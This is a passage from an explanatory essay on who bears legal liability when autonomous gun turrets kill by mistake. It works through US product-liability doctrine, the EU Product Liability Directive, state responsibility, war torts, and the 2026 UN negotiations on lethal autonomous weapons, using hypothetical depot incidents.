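The reversed comparison is harder to classify. The finished code departs from the plan, which fits the definition of a manufacturing defect, but all forty guns contain the same wrong line, and lawyers usually treat an error in every copy of a program as a design defect. The classification matters little for the hunter's family, because the plan already provides the alternative design, and typing "greater than" would have added no expense.

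The raider's relatives would have to prove a design defect, and they could point to the SGR-A1's reported ability to recognise raised arms to show that a safer design was feasible. The maker would reply that the raider had broken into a depot with a rifle, and in many states a court would reduce the damages for that.

The old man's case also concerns design, and his widow has to propose a better one. A threshold of 0.98 would have saved him, but it would also let more armed raiders through, so the maker could call it unreasonable. A stronger proposal is to add pictures of people carrying sticks, umbrellas and rakes to the classifier's training data. Under a rough test that the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a careful person takes a precaution if its burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*. Suppose the extra pictures and tests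 cost $500,000. With the visitor numbers assumed earlier, the forty turrets kill one unarmed person in five years on average. If retraining halved these mistakes, it would save half a life over that period. American regulators commonly value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million, so the benefit is at least $5 million, ten times the cost.

She would still have to show that the new pictures would have made a difference for her husband. Her experts could test this by retraining the classifier and running it on the picture of him with his stick, but only if the court made the maker hand over its data.

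That experiment could also support a claim of manufacturing defect. If the training recipe is the design, and nine of ten classifiers made from it recognise the stick as harmless, a lawyer could argue that the installed one departs from its intended design. If the argument succeeded, the maker would be liable no matter how careful it had been. American courts have rarely had to rule on this argument, and a judge might well reject it because the maker chose that classifier and copied it deliberately.

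### Inferring a defect from the malfunction

Sometimes nobody can tell what went wrong, because the machine burned or its computer kept no record. The Restatement lets a court infer that the product was defective when sold, without proof of a specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else, such as misuse or bad maintenance. American lawyers call this the *malfunction doctrine*. It typically applies when a product fails to perform its "manifestly intended function", as when a new car's brakes do not work.

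Claimants have applied the doctrine to software. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim about a Toyota that had allegedly accelerated by itself, although the claimant's experts could not identify the software fault that opened the throttle. The judge thought a jury could infer a defect from the rest of the evidence.

People who think the depot turret only did what it was programmed to do treat "malfunction" and "design error" as alternatives, so proving a design error disproves a malfunction. A lawyer who relies on this doctrine uses "malfunction" to mean something that anyone at the scene can see and that is evidence of a defect, whether that defect turns out to be in the steel or the code.

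The inference is stronger for the guard at the gate than for the old man. Suppose that 5 per cent of guns have a weak pin, and that these guns swing round by themselves a thousand times as often as sound ones. If a gun swings round by itself, the odds that it has a weak pin are 0.05 × 1,000 to 0.95 × 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. Now suppose that 5 per cent of turret models have a carelessly trained classifier that mistakes ten unarmed people in a thousand for armed ones, while the others mistake one. After a single mistake, the odds that the model is a careless one are 0.05 × 10 to 0.95 × 1, a probability of about 34 per cent. A civil court normally requires more than 50 per cent. Good classifiers also make mistakes, so one mistake is fairly weak evidence of careless training. The widow would do better to argue for the alternative design.

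### When the government approved the design

An American arms maker has a further defence, which comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia in 1983 but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. A jury awarded him $725,000. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

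1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that choosing a design for military equipment means trading safety against combat effectiveness. Congress had shielded the government from lawsuits over such judgements. If families could sue contractors over the same judgements, he argued, the contractors would raise their prices to cover the cost and the government would pay anyway.

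The second condition turns the first view's claim, that the gun did what its specification required, into a legal defence for the maker.

| Incident | Likely kind of defect | Did the gun conform to what the government approved? | Is the maker protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared pin | Manufacturing, if only this pin was weak | No | No |
| Reversed comparison | Usually design, though the code departs from the plan | No | No |
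| Surrendering raider | Design | Yes | Probably, if officials studied the firing rule |
| Old man with a walking stick | Design | Yes, if the specification allowed one error in a thousand | Depends on how closely officials examined the classifier |

The last entry depends on the words "reasonably precise". Scalia gave the example of a government that orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity but not how to build it. The maker is then free to add a safety feature that state law requires, so it gets no protection for leaving the feature out. A turret specification that states only a maximum error rate resembles that order, since the maker chose the training pictures alone. The defence is stronger if officials reviewed the pictures, argued about which objects to include and accepted the result. In a 1989 case about the deaths of Navy divers, a federal appeals court held that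 an official who merely stamps a contractor's drawings has not approved them in the sense that Boyle requires. An official could do no more than stamp millions of parameters, so the dispute would be about the data and the tests.

Scalia added the third condition because contractors would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about dangers, but it covers only dangers the supplier knows of. The depot turret's maker had to disclose the error rate it had measured, but it had nothing to disclose about walking sticks because it had never tested any. A maker that tests narrowly therefore has less to report, and can truthfully say it knew of no other dangers. This is a serious weakness in the rule for learned perception, because testing is the only way to discover most of the mistakes.

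A court may dismiss a lawsuit over a combat death without considering this defence. In July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies involved in the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), holding that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to those at whom the military directs force, even by mistake. If the depot is in a war zone, the widow would probably lose an American lawsuit for that reason, whatever was in the specification.

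### The European directive

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier sales. If a separate company trained the turret's classifier, that company can be liable as the maker of a component.

The directive has no exception for weapons. Its definition of a product includes all movable goods, and its exclusions include damage from nuclear accidents and free software that nobody supplies commercially. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, expressly excludes systems that serve only military purposes. The directive's wording therefore covers a turret that a company sells to a European army. It is uncertain whether courts will apply it that way, because governments can invoke a clause in the EU treaties that protects their essential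 security interests in the arms trade. A victim outside the EU would also have to show that European law governs the claim.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A raider is not entitled to expect a safe gun, but a man on a walk can fairly expect that it won't mistake his stick for a rifle. Under the directive's version of the malfunction doctrine, a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, though the maker can rebut the presumption. The gun that swung round while firing at a raider would qualify. Against the old man's widow, the maker would argue that its classifier worked normally and so did not malfunction. She could then rely on another presumption, which applies if technical complexity makes proof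 excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely.

A maker has much less protection here than under Boyle. It can escape liability if legal requirements caused the defect, but a specification in a purchase contract does not seem to be a legal requirement. It can also plead that nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the gun. That defence depends on the general state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what the maker knew. In 2026 anyone could discover that a classifier misreads walking sticks by carrying one past it, so a maker that didn't know about the defect would still be liable.

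### When the state is responsible

International law treats an army's conduct as the conduct of its state. Rules set out in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body that codifies international law, count a soldier's act on duty as an act of the state even if he exceeded his authority or disobeyed orders. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a war responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Soldiers installed the turret and switched it on, so its shots are the state's acts even though the turret is not a person, and whether or not it "decided" anything. If a private firm guards the depot, anyone holding the state responsible must also show that the firm was exercising governmental authority or acting on the state's instructions or under its control.

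The state owes reparation only if the act also broke one of its obligations. A plea of malfunction or mistake is relevant to whether it did.

The Commission's list of excuses includes *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply. A pin that shears without warning might qualify. The excuse fails if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk, so an army that kept using such guns after ten pins had broken could hardly rely on it. The excuse also does not fit the old man's death, because the gun ran normally and the state had chosen to install it, so nothing prevented the state from complying.

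Honest mistake is not on the list. According to the Commission, fault is not a general requirement either, so a state can break an obligation without intending to, unless that obligation includes a mental element. A mistake can still matter, depending on what the obligation requires. The 1977 protocol, for example, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian. An army that did so and was still wrong has kept that rule, but international lawyers disagree about whether it has also kept the rule against attacking civilians.

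The airliner case could have settled the point, but the International Court of Justice never ruled on the crew's mistake. Iran sued the United States there in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

The answer is clearer in human rights law, at least for killings outside a battle. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, the Irish republican armed group, because they believed the three were about to set off a bomb by remote control. None of them had a weapon or a detonator. In *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. But it held by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life. The authorities had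 let the suspects enter Gibraltar, had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and had sent soldiers trained to shoot to kill.

That reasoning applies very well to the depot. The state put a gun that shoots people behind a fence with a gap in it, gave one man eight screens to watch, and made little allowance for a wrong label. Those are faults of planning, and the operator's honest belief doesn't excuse them. The vote in McCann was narrow, however, which is a reason for some caution.

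States also have a duty that arises before anyone dies. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires a party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires legal reviews anyway. A reviewer could notice from the depot turret's firing rule that it ignores surrender, but could assess the mistake about the stick only if the engineers' tests had revealed it. States need not publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn what a reviewer considered. If engineers retrain a classifier after a review, the review does not cover the new version.

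### Liability without fault

In *War Torts*, the article mentioned earlier on criminal liability for deploying autonomous weapons, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that these weapons will sometimes do things that look like war crimes, such as shooting down a passenger jet, without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Her main proposal is to make states strictly liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons, so that victims would not have to prove that anybody was careless. This would be an international equivalent of tort law, under which somebody who injures another person may have to pay even if the act was not a crime. In a later article, she proposed that states should pay for civilian harm in war even when the attack was lawful.

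A 1972 treaty on damage from space objects offers a precedent from outside warfare. It makes a state that launches a space object absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground. When the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada sought compensation under the treaty, and the Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars.

Strict liability would make the dispute about malfunction almost irrelevant to the old man's widow, because she would not need to know whether the fault lay in the pictures or the threshold. The state would also have a financial reason to demand better tests, since it would pay for the mistakes that testing missed.

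The main objection is that paying compensation regardless of fault condemns nobody. A rich state could treat dead passers-by as a running cost, and an official who ignored three warnings would look no worse than one who had taken every precaution. Crootof answers that war torts would supplement war crimes, not replace them, so prosecutors could still charge the official who ignored the warnings. This meets the objection in extreme cases, but less well in ordinary ones, where prosecutors cannot prove intent and the relatives want somebody to say that the killing was wrong. The objection applies more strongly to her broader version than to her first, which at least requires a court or tribunal to find a violation.

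States would also have to agree to such a system, and those that use these weapons most would expect to pay the most.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The latest negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons show how much states are willing to accept. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, where any one country can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked out "elements of an instrument" on these weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December 2025 draft, shows what it had provisionally settled. The draft would ban the use of a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It says states should test weapons in realistic simulations and review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets.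 They should also reduce bias in data sets, which could reasonably include a lack of any pictures of walking sticks.

The same draft says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and stays with states, parties to a conflict and individuals. To reduce unintended engagements, states should give operators understandable interfaces and train them in what a weapon can and cannot do. They must also have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may involve violations. The draft sets up no fund or court for victims, so a victim's family would still depend on existing rules.

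At consultations in January 2026, some participants complained that the December draft left out earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners. By July that wording was back in the draft rules that the ICRC defended, in a paragraph that also required weapons to be explainable.

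The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, tried to save that paragraph on 3 September. He said some delegations did not regard its terms as agreed concepts of humanitarian law. An automatic transcript of the session, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that he added explanations of the terms. He also replaced a requirement that people understand the weapon with a weaker one that it *can* be understood. He trimmed a paragraph near the end, probably the one on internal investigations, so that it would not interfere in states' "internal matters".

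The experts adopted their report on the night of 4 September, and the final version contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). References to design and development were also removed. That matters for the depot turret because its maker left out a rule on surrender and built in the mistake about sticks. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others. It has an interest in the matter because it campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained afterwards that a few delegations had demanded important deletions at the last minute.

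The report does keep a requirement of human control and judgement, restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and measures on responsibility and accountability. When In den Bosch presented it to the parties, he said its risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. His speech is in the UN's transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

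The report's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do. According to a UN transcript of 4 September, In den Bosch said that what a system was designed for makes no difference. A gun like the Super aEgis II, which can fire by itself but whose customers all chose to require a password, would therefore seem to count as one.

The text may have little binding force. At the same meeting, Türkiye declared that the elements create no new legal obligations, that each state reviews weapons according to its own duties, and that nothing in the report requires a state to share source code or training data. An outside investigator would need that code and data to retrain the turret's classifier.

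### A mandate without a decision on binding rules

The parties met again in November to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating binding rules, according to an Associated Press report, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to do so. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", as the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the parties chose a weaker verb, which appears in English reports as "develop" or "elaborate". The experts are to work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. It could become a binding protocol or remain a set of guidelines. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the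 United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of a binding commitment.

The ICRC regretted the result. It repeated its call for a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, Anews reported from Geneva. For weapons that remain legal, it would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example of a target this would rule out is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to its usual passengers before the weapon strikes.

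The United States holds that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that governments should apply it through their own rules. Like Russia, it prefers national guidelines to a binding treaty, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and in September it wanted more flexibility on human judgement. In 2025 its delegates had warned against "a subjective approach that varies in its implementation" from state to state. Austria answered that the 1977 protocol already links control to predictability and that a new technology can justify a new concept, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia said at the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions.

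The American position is stronger than its critics tend to admit. Existing law already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit, whereas a treaty might take years and bind only the states that join. A ban on "unpredictable" weapons would also have to define how much a user must be able to predict. Associated Press reports that the ICRC contrasts such weapons with a bullet, which has a predictable trajectory, but that comparison does not provide the definition.

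But the American position leaves each government to judge the hardest matters privately. Existing law sets no maximum error rate and does not specify what a test must include. If a state bought forty depot turrets in 2027, its own lawyers would review them, probably in secret, relying on the maker's tests.
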